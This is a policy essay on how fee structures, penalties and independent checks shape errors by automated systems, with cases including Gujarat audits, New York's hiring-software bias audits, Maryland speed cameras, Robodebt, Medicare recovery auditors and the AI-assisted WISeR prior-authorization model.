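How well checks deter false reports also depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of being checked and would lose $20,000 in future profit if a check exposed a false report. The expected loss is $4,000, so the auditor would gain on average by taking any larger bribe. A small textile plant might not offer that much, but an operator hiding a $1 million overcharge easily could. Checking 20% of the work may therefore be enough for factories but too little for a large insurer, unless the auditor also risks prosecution.

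Duflo and colleagues followed the reform for two years and warn that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 and produced benefits worth $7,300 per plant.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain software to screen job applicants to get a "bias audit" every year and publish a summary. The employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. If the software passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

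*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that the auditor must not have helped to develop or distribute the software, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. This rule excludes shareholders but still allows an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year.

An employer earns nothing by rejecting a good applicant, so bias in hiring software is not strictly a profitable error. But an audit that finds bias can be expensive for the employer, because applicants' lawyers can use it in court. The law is therefore a test of whether operators will publish findings that could cost them money.

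Few employers have published the audits of hiring software required by New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the web pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audits. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

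The published audits look unusually good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it, much as Baltimore did with the audit of its cameras. Employers have an incentive to withhold a bad audit because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost far more.

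Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. New York City does not keep a central collection of the audits, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

Many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and auditors left them out of the ratios. Suppose the software passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. If it also passed only 10 of 50 women whose sex was not recorded, the true ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often put a tool's ratio below 0.8.

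New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection looked at 32 published audits and identified one problem. The New York State Comptroller, the state's elected auditor, then reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so its low count of problems was partly due to calls that didn't get through. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

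The comptroller's review resembled the colleges' checks in Gujarat in that the city department neither chose the reviewer nor paid for the review. But it came more than two years after the law took effect and covered only 32 audits.

### Audits that platforms and AI developers buy

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to have an independent audit every year. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) compares it with New York's law. The EU's rules are much stricter. The fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. A platform that receives anything short of a fully positive opinion must explain within a month how it will respond. It must also publish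 the audit report, but may remove confidential information.

The platform still picks and pays the auditor. A ban on fees that depend on the result does not stop a platform from hiring a friendlier firm the following year, as the factories in Gujarat could. The European Commission could run checks similar to the colleges', because the Act lets it appoint outside experts to monitor a platform. If the Commission told platforms that it would repeat a random fifth of each audit, auditors would have a stronger reason to report accurately.

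AI developers face weaker requirements. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators unless, for example, they cannot find a qualified one. A draft of SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the law. Another California bill that year, SB 813, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Developers could have looked for the most lenient certifier.

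In January 2026 a new non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, published *Frontier AI Auditing*. It proposes four levels of assurance, which would help readers tell a brief test from a thorough investigation. The lowest is close to current practice, and the highest is strict enough to support a treaty between rival countries. Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* sorts audits by scope and independence. An audit can have broad scope but limited independence. For example, METR had deep access to Anthropic's internal data when it assessed how fast the company's research was speeding up, but Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published.

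### A common pool and its problems

Under the Gujarat design, every operator of a given type of automated system would pay into a pool. An assigner would pick auditors by lottery, pay them a fixed fee and have someone else repeat part of their work. If 100 cities run speed cameras, a yearly audit costs $50,000, and a fifth of the audits are repeated in full, the pool needs $6 million a year, or $60,000 per city, including $1 million for the repeats. The charge should not be a share of the fines, because the auditors' budget would then depend on fines, as Monroeville's did.

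US legislators have considered a similar idea for credit ratings, where bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies for some complex bonds, but Congress replaced the plan with a study. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

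An assigned auditor may have trouble getting the data, since access is difficult even for a hired auditor, whose client wants the report finished. New York's law applies to employers, but vendors usually hold the software and its records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Whoever assigns the auditor would therefore need a legal right to the records, and could count a case with missing records as an error. Even these powers may not be enough, because about 30% of the Gujarat plants submitted no report in a typical year, with or without an assigned auditor, although the regulator could shut them down for it.

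Some systems are also hard to audit without experience. Two laboratories can measure the same chimney, but an insurer's claims software takes longer to learn, and very few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Choosing the auditor by lottery offers limited protection when there are only three candidates and all of them may hope to work for the developer later. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client's business takes time to learn. Public bodies aren't always expert enough either. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US government's regular tests of face recognition software failed for years to measure differences between racial groups. After outside researchers drew attention to the problem, the testers found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as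 often as white men.

Vendors have a fair concern about trade secrets, since an auditor who sees their software may audit a competitor next month. Confidentiality agreements with heavy penalties can address most of this concern, because the public does not need to see the code. The operator should not be able to withhold the share of flags that are wrong, the sample size or the margin of error. The law could list these figures in advance so that nobody negotiates over them after seeing the result. Protecting trade secrets is harder with advanced AI, because METR's most informative evidence about Anthropic was also information that could help competitors. A government body with security clearance could read such evidence in full, but the public would then have to trust that body.

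Operators may also influence the assigner. If a government runs the audited system, its own ministers shouldn't appoint the assigner. England's transport department, for example, appointed one of its own directors to review the motorway cameras. A separately elected auditor, like New York's comptroller, is safer. A public lottery makes it hard to steer a friendly auditor to a particular operator, but industry can still try to influence who is eligible, how much the job pays and which systems the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues note that industry lobbying shaped how New York's law defined hiring software, and that this definition let many employers conclude the law didn't apply to them.

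An assigner also needs a complete list of the systems to audit. In August 2026 the state comptroller reported that New York City relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city answered that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. But an agency that leaves a tool off the list would keep it out of the lottery.

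## Changing what the operator earns from an error

An agency has less reason to hide a system from auditors if it loses nothing when they find errors. Governments have tried to achieve this by moving the money out of the operator's control and by making someone pay for each error.

### Money the operator can't spend

England sends speeding fines to the Treasury, so a wrong fine earns the camera operator nothing. In the search model, a much smaller penalty is then enough to make searching for errors worthwhile. But some penalty is still necessary, and for years National Highways did not check its cameras against its signs, despite the prospect of one.

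Budget decisions can undo the separation between an agency and the penalties it collects. Suppose an agency costs $20 million a year to run and sends $5 million in penalties to the treasury. If finance officials cut its grant whenever the penalties fall, the agency depends on the penalties as much as if it kept them. Operators can also receive the money by another route. Missouri's constitution requires the proceeds of property that police seize to go to the state's schools, but police departments handed cases to federal agencies, which returned up to 80% of the proceeds to the departments. In England, when a driver takes a speed awareness course instead of paying a fine, the money goes to the course provider and the police rather than the Treasury.

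A finance ministry could also refuse to count forecast savings from a new system until someone has checked a random sample of its decisions. Robodebt's A$1.1 billion would not have counted until officials had tested its income averaging. The agency would still expect the money, but no minister would have to announce a shortfall if it did not arrive.

A department could get round this rule by running an unusually careful trial, as HMRC did by accident with Child Benefit, so the ministry should count savings from the system as it really runs. The rule also makes it harder for departments to get money for staff, because they use forecasts to do so. HMRC might not have got its extra staff if it couldn't have promised savings first.

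### Flat fees and who "operates" a camera

If a vendor gets a share of each fine, it profits from wrong tickets even if the city doesn't. Maryland legislators anticipated this risk when they let Montgomery County, outside Washington, use speed cameras. They barred any contractor that "operates" the cameras from taking a fee that depended on the number of tickets.

The county's vendor, Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), nevertheless received $16.25 for each paid ticket from a fixed camera, according to another council's minutes found by the Washington Times (2008). County officials argued that the police operated the cameras, because officers chose the sites and decided whether a driver had broken the law. ACS said it maintained the cameras, processed the violations and mailed the notices. Brian Frosh, a state senator who had supported the law, said contractors were not supposed to get a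 "bounty".

Drivers sued in 2008 and lost four years later. According to HuffPost, Maryland's highest court held that the legislature had not given anyone the right to sue, so it never decided whether the payments were legal. Washington Examiner's *Court* adds that drivers could not recover their fines even if the cameras were operating illegally. By then Xerox, which had bought ACS, was getting about $19 of every $40 ticket in Baltimore County. A circuit judge ruled in February 2013 that those payments were illegal, about six years after Montgomery County started making similar ones.

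The Maryland General Assembly rewrote the ban in its *Speed Monitoring Systems Reform Act of 2014*. The ban now covers a contractor that operates the cameras "in any manner" or that administers or processes the tickets, which leaves little room for Montgomery County's argument. But the legislators also added that the fee may not depend on the number of tickets "on a per-ticket basis", and a vendor might argue that these words allow a monthly fee that rises in steps with that number. Existing contracts had until June 2017 to comply.

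Montgomery County now pays its vendor $5,995 a month for each speed camera, according to Montgomery Perspective's *Inspector General Finds Lax Oversight of County Speed Camera Program* (2025). The same contract still pays $26.50 for each paid red-light ticket. Under a flat fee, the vendor gains nothing from a wrong speeding ticket, but it loses nothing if a camera produces bad pictures or none. The county's inspector general estimated that the speed cameras led to prosecutable tickets in about 44% of the activity they captured, and found that the county had no clear idea how many cameras were capturing valid violations, as WTOP's *Are Montgomery County's speed cameras working properly?* (2025) reports. The other 56% were not necessarily errors, but the county was paying the full fee without this information. It could claim damages for cameras that didn't work, but the Montgomery County Office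 of Inspector General reports that the county revised the contract's schedule in 2023 because the vendor wasn't meeting the original terms.

A flat fee also shifts the incentive to issue more tickets from the vendor to the operator. At $40 a ticket, a camera that costs $5,995 a month needs 150 paid tickets a month to cover its fee. Cameras that reduce speeding produce fewer tickets over time. The Maryland Office of Program Evaluation and Government Accountability's *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) followed nine new cameras and found that violations were 42% lower a year after they started. By then, three of the nine were recording fewer than 110 violations a month. At the fee Montgomery County pays, those three would lose money even if every driver paid. The cheapest way for a county to make up the difference would be to move the cameras or approve more doubtful records.

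Baltimore officials faced this pressure after the city changed vendors in 2013. *Baltimore, Maryland Looks To Revive Traffic Cameras* describes a city council report on the changeover. The report found that, while the cameras were not fully working, word came down that the city was "losing a million dollars a month." Officials discussed a bonus that the new vendor, Brekford, could have earned while issuing up to 250 wrong tickets every month.

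### Maryland's 5% limit

The 2014 act also makes vendors pay for errors. Every contract between a local government and a speed camera vendor must contain this rule:

- If more than 5% of the potential violations that the vendor submits for review in a calendar year are erroneous, the vendor owes damages for each erroneous one.
- The damages are at least 50% of the fine, plus any reimbursements that the local government has paid.

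The local government may also cancel the contract if errors exceed a limit set in the contract. An erroneous violation is one that appears inaccurate because of a technical matter under the vendor's control, such as a wrongly measured speed, a picture of a stationary car or a camera with an expired calibration certificate. The limit and the damages are still in force, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 21-809*. Fines now range from $40 to $425 depending on the speed, so the minimum damages range from $20 to $212.50.

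Because the damages apply to every error once the rate passes 5%, a vendor that submits 100,000 records at $40 each pays nothing for 5,000 errors and at least $100,020 for 5,001. A vendor that expects a 2% error rate has no reason under this rule to reduce it to 1%. One close to the limit in November could lower its rate by submitting a large batch of easy, certain records.

The rule rewards a local government for looking for errors if it expects to find a great many, but one that expects to find few does better not to look. Suppose the government finds 4,000 wrong tickets, all already paid, among those 100,000 records. It refunds $160,000 and gets nothing back. If it finds 6,000, it refunds $240,000, and the vendor owes it $240,000 plus $120,000 in damages. Above the limit, then, the government ends up with $60 for each wrong ticket it finds, after the refund, compared with the $40 it would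 have kept by saying nothing.

In practice the 5% has depended on records that nobody was keeping or that the vendor held. Baltimore, for example, had no error reports to show its auditors in 2018, and the auditors thought that tickets the city had already issued shouldn't count. The act seems to cover more than they assumed. It requires a local official to void any issued ticket that turns out to be an erroneous violation, and there would be no reimbursements to recover if only unissued tickets counted.

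That official is a useful safeguard, because the act bars anyone who works for the vendor or has reviewed tickets before from the role. But the official acts only when the driver asks in time, and can't treat a ticket as erroneous solely because a court dismissed it, so a driver's win in court doesn't necessarily add to the count. The Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission (2025) must publish the number of tickets voided as errors for each camera, which would make a bad camera easier to spot if the drivers it tickets complain.

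Maryland issued more than 2.5 million speed camera tickets in the 2025 financial year. In a 2026 evaluation, the state's program evaluation office found that less than 4% of recorded violations were dismissed. That figure includes dismissals for emergency vehicles as well as equipment errors, so it isn't an error rate. Vendors usually hold the detailed data. The office waited months for some of it, and one local government couldn't supply any because of a contract dispute with its vendor.

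### Refunds that cost more than the error earned

A bill that the Maryland legislature rejected in 2014 would have required whoever maintained the camera to pay the driver $125 each time a court found a ticket erroneous (LegiScan, *MD HB71*, 2014). That is about three times a $40 fine, but if only one wrongly ticketed driver in 40 wins in court, the average payment is about $3 per wrong ticket.

The $125 would also have changed how many drivers went to court. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2014) on a version for Baltimore alone warned that trials might increase, potentially significantly. Some drivers who really had been speeding would also have contested their tickets. If one in four wrongly ticketed drivers had contested and won, the expected cost would have been about $31 per wrongful ticket.

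Paying people automatically matters more than the size of the multiple. Let *a* be the share of the wrongly taken money that the operator has to answer for once someone has found the flaw. Ignoring the cost of the search itself, an operator gains by looking when:

*q* × *a* × (1 + *m*) > 1

Let *q* be the probability that an error is discovered, *a* the share of affected people who are paid, and *m* the total penalty as a multiple of the money taken. If everyone gets a refund automatically, *a* is 1, and a 5% discovery probability requires a total penalty of 20 times the money taken to cancel the operator's expected gain. If only one person in ten applies, the penalty must be 200 times the money taken. A "double your money back" promise that one customer in 40 uses costs the company a twentieth of what it overcharged. Companies can also quietly reduce *a* by offering credits that expire or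 by asking for receipts that few people keep.

Actual settlements have been far below these multiples. By 2017 Michigan had refunded about $21 million to people it had falsely accused of fraud, and the class action later added $20 million.

| Case | Money taken | Total repaid | Multiple | Discovery probability above which a search would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, after the 2021 settlement | A$751 million | A$863 million | 1.15 | 87% |
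| Robodebt, after the 2026 settlement | A$751 million | up to A$1,412 million | 1.9 | 53% |
| Michigan, refunds and class action | about $21 million | about $41 million | 2 | 51% |

The Michigan row counts only the refunds as money the state wrongly took, which favors the state. Its penalty fund grew by more than $66 million in about a year, and nobody has published how much of that came from false findings. The second Robodebt total is a maximum and includes money for lawyers and administration.

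Officials in 2015 could not have expected a multiple of 1.9, though it might seem enough to deter a scheme that sent debts to more than 400,000 people, since somebody was bound to notice. The figure would have stayed at 1.15 without the Royal Commission's documents, and the last of the money arrives eleven years after the scheme began, under a different government. None of the money came out of the pay of anyone who had decided not to check.

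Michigan has also made each false accusation less profitable. At the end of 2017 its legislature cut the penalty for a first offence from four times the benefits to an amount equal to them. A false accusation over $10,000 in benefits now produces a bill for $20,000 instead of $50,000. The cut lowers the gain from all errors, including those no one finds, but it doesn't help detect them.

### Paying the people who find errors

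The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards make errors more likely to be discovered, because the people most likely to know about an error work for the operator. But the rewards can be slow, and they aren't guaranteed. Benjamin Poehling sued UnitedHealth in 2011 and may well get nothing.

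The act also rewards people only for finding money taken from the government, so a benefits clerk who shows that the government is taking money from claimants gets no share. If Australia had offered 10% of what it wrongly collected under Robodebt, the first person to prove the fault could have earned A$75 million. Such a reward would also give an employee who finds an overcharge in its first month a reason to wait while it grows. The act partly deals with this by barring a second suit over the same facts, so anyone who waits risks losing the whole reward to a colleague.

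Medicare pays outsiders to look for errors on a much larger scale. In December 2006, during a trial that ran from 2005 to 2008, Congress told Medicare to hire recovery auditors across the country. These companies examine bills Medicare has already paid and receive a share of whatever they correct, originally between 9% and 12.5% for most bills. They earn the fee whether Medicare paid a hospital too much or too little, and must return it if an appeal overturns the finding.

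Medicare's recovery auditors earn a percentage of the payments they correct, whether the error was an overpayment or an underpayment. In the 2013 financial year they corrected $3.75 billion of payments, and $3.65 billion of that, or 97%, was money that hospitals and others had to give back. Hospitals probably are overpaid more often than underpaid, because they employ people to bill for everything they can. But the auditors also earn more from large corrections. If an auditor decided that a patient who stayed one night should not have been admitted, the hospital could lose the whole payment for the stay, often thousands of dollars. Correcting an underpayment usually moves only the difference between two prices. So auditors can end up looking mostly for overpayments even when the fee rate is the same in both directions.

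At first, having to return the fee did little to deter errors. In 2010 and 2011, hospitals and doctors appealed only 6% of the findings against them and won 44% of those appeals. An auditor therefore lost its fee on fewer than 3% of findings, however many were actually wrong. Hospitals later appealed far more often, and the office that hears the appeals fell so far behind that it stopped assigning most new cases to judges. In 2014 Medicare offered to settle disputed hospital stays for 68% of their value. It then changed the rules so that auditors would not be paid for a finding until it had survived the second level of appeal.

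Contingency fees could work in the public's favour too, but not for small, scattered errors. Baltimore's secret audit cost up to $280 a ticket. If 10% of tickets were wrong and each fine was $40, an auditor would find an average of $4 in wrong charges per ticket checked and earn 50 cents from a 12.5% fee. An auditor paid this way would ignore random mistakes and look for a single fault that affects thousands of people, as Robodebt's averaging did.

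### WISeR: companies that earn from refusals

In January 2026 Medicare began paying companies for spending they prevent. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must either ask for approval before giving any of 13 kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections in the spine, or have their bills reviewed before Medicare pays. Six companies use AI to help decide the requests.

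CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* sets out how to calculate the company's payment for a refused bill. The calculation starts with what Medicare would have paid, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. With a hypothetical 10% discount and 20% payment rate, refusing a $5,000 treatment would earn the company $900 before the adjustment.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists safeguards against wrong refusals:

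- A human clinician must review every refusal.
- CMS audits decisions, lowers the pay of inaccurate companies and may expel those with many errors.
- Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and the company gets only one payment per patient.
- A company gets no payment, or must give it back, if a refusal ends in a successful appeal.

Low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing (EFF 2026). Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 requests of equal value and earns full pay. If it also wrongly refuses 200 and loses 20 of those on appeal, it is paid for 1,180, and a 10% cut reduces that to the equivalent of 1,062 full payments. With a 10% cut, the company gains from wrong refusals once those that are not overturned exceed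 about 11% of its correct ones, unless CMS expels it or doctors resubmit so often that the extra work cancels the gain.

Appeals also miss treatment that was never given. A patient can appeal only a denied claim, and no claim for a treatment exists until a doctor has provided it. If a doctor won't operate without an assurance of payment, the patient has nothing to appeal and the company has nothing to return. The recovery auditors, by contrast, made their mistakes after the patient had been treated, and the money came from hospitals that could afford lawyers.

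EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the reviewer for Washington, refused more than it approved. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved the first time and 84% after review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, so more than half of the requests refused at first were later approved. The first refusals may have been wrong, or doctors may only have left out a document.

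High refusal rates don't prove error here, because CMS chose treatments that it believed doctors were overusing. Outsiders haven't been able to measure the errors either. In June, Representative DelBene's office (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data. A random sample of refusals, judged by doctors who don't know the company's answer, would settle much of the argument. CMS is not ideal for commissioning this review, since Medicare keeps most of the money that a wrong refusal saves.

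The delays are better documented. One request waited 83 days for an answer that CMS had promised within three. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, draws on a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington. According to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, the hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hanson also reports that CMS had sent warning letters to four of the six companies by March. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter.

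Some of these problems came from a rushed launch and had little to do with how the companies earn their money. Innovaccer, the reviewer for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was, even though its fee rewards refusals. CMS's letters are evidence that it was monitoring the companies, but they mostly concern lateness and missing paperwork, which are easier to detect than wrong refusals.

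In May 2026, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, a decision by Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating WISeR. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December.

### The cost of too much caution

Penalties for false positives can also go too far, but a penalty that only slightly exceeds the gain from an error can still be too small. Suppose a benefits agency loses $1,000 whenever it misses a fraudster and collects $1,000 from each false debt. If outsiders discover one false debt in 20, and the agency must pay 21 times the amount of each one discovered, a false debt costs it $1,050 in penalties on average, $50 more than it brought in. By Elkan's rule, the agency should then accuse anyone with at least about a 5% chance of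 fraud, which is still very harsh on claimants.

Now suppose the legislature adds an audit that catches every false debt but leaves the multiple at 21. Each false debt then costs the agency $20,000 more than it earns, and the threshold rises to 95%. The agency would not pursue a claimant who is 90% likely to be a fraudster. The multiple makes sense only because most errors go undetected, so it should fall as audits improve. If every error were found, a total of twice the debt would put the threshold at 50%.

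Maryland's act counts the wrong records that vendors submit but not the good ones they throw away, so a vendor on a flat fee loses nothing by discarding anything doubtful. A city could correct for this by also sampling the discarded records and charging the vendor for both kinds of error.

### Michigan's pandemic losses

After the MiDAS scandal, Michigan's unemployment agency paid about $8.5 billion on probably fraudulent claims between March 2020 and September 2021. That estimate comes from Deloitte, which the state hired to investigate and which reported in December 2021. About $2.8 billion went to impostors using other people's identities, and the rest to people who had probably misstated their circumstances. The total was between a fifth and a quarter of all the benefits the state paid.

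The scandal may have caused this, though this is unproven. The state had stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, cut its penalties, and settled lawsuits over false accusations. Its staff had good reason to fear accusing another innocent person, and that fear could have led them to pay doubtful claims.

But states without such a scandal also lost billions. California estimated its losses at about $20 billion, and GAO estimated national losses at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. Congress had created a new programme for people who didn't normally qualify, such as the self-employed, and at first they could get money by declaring themselves eligible. Organised criminals used stolen names to file claims in many states. Agencies everywhere were under pressure to pay millions of newly unemployed people quickly.

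Michigan's agency wasn't timid, either. In the spring of 2020 it flagged almost a third of its claims for possible fraud. Some of its mistakes had nothing to do with caution. State auditors found that its application for the new federal programme listed grounds for eligibility that federal rules did not allow, which led to about $3.9 billion in payments to people who didn't qualify. Its payments were already the least accurate in the country in 2019.

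Michigan's share of fraudulent payments looks higher than the national share, and the scandal could explain some of the gap. But Deloitte and GAO counted fraud differently, which may account for part or all of it. No one has published the evidence needed to show that the scandal mattered, which would include the fraud checks the agency dropped because of it and the value of the pandemic claims those checks would have stopped. The reforms after MiDAS mainly restricted how the state could accuse people of lying and take their money. They still allowed it to check a claimant's identity before the first payment, which would have stopped the impostors.
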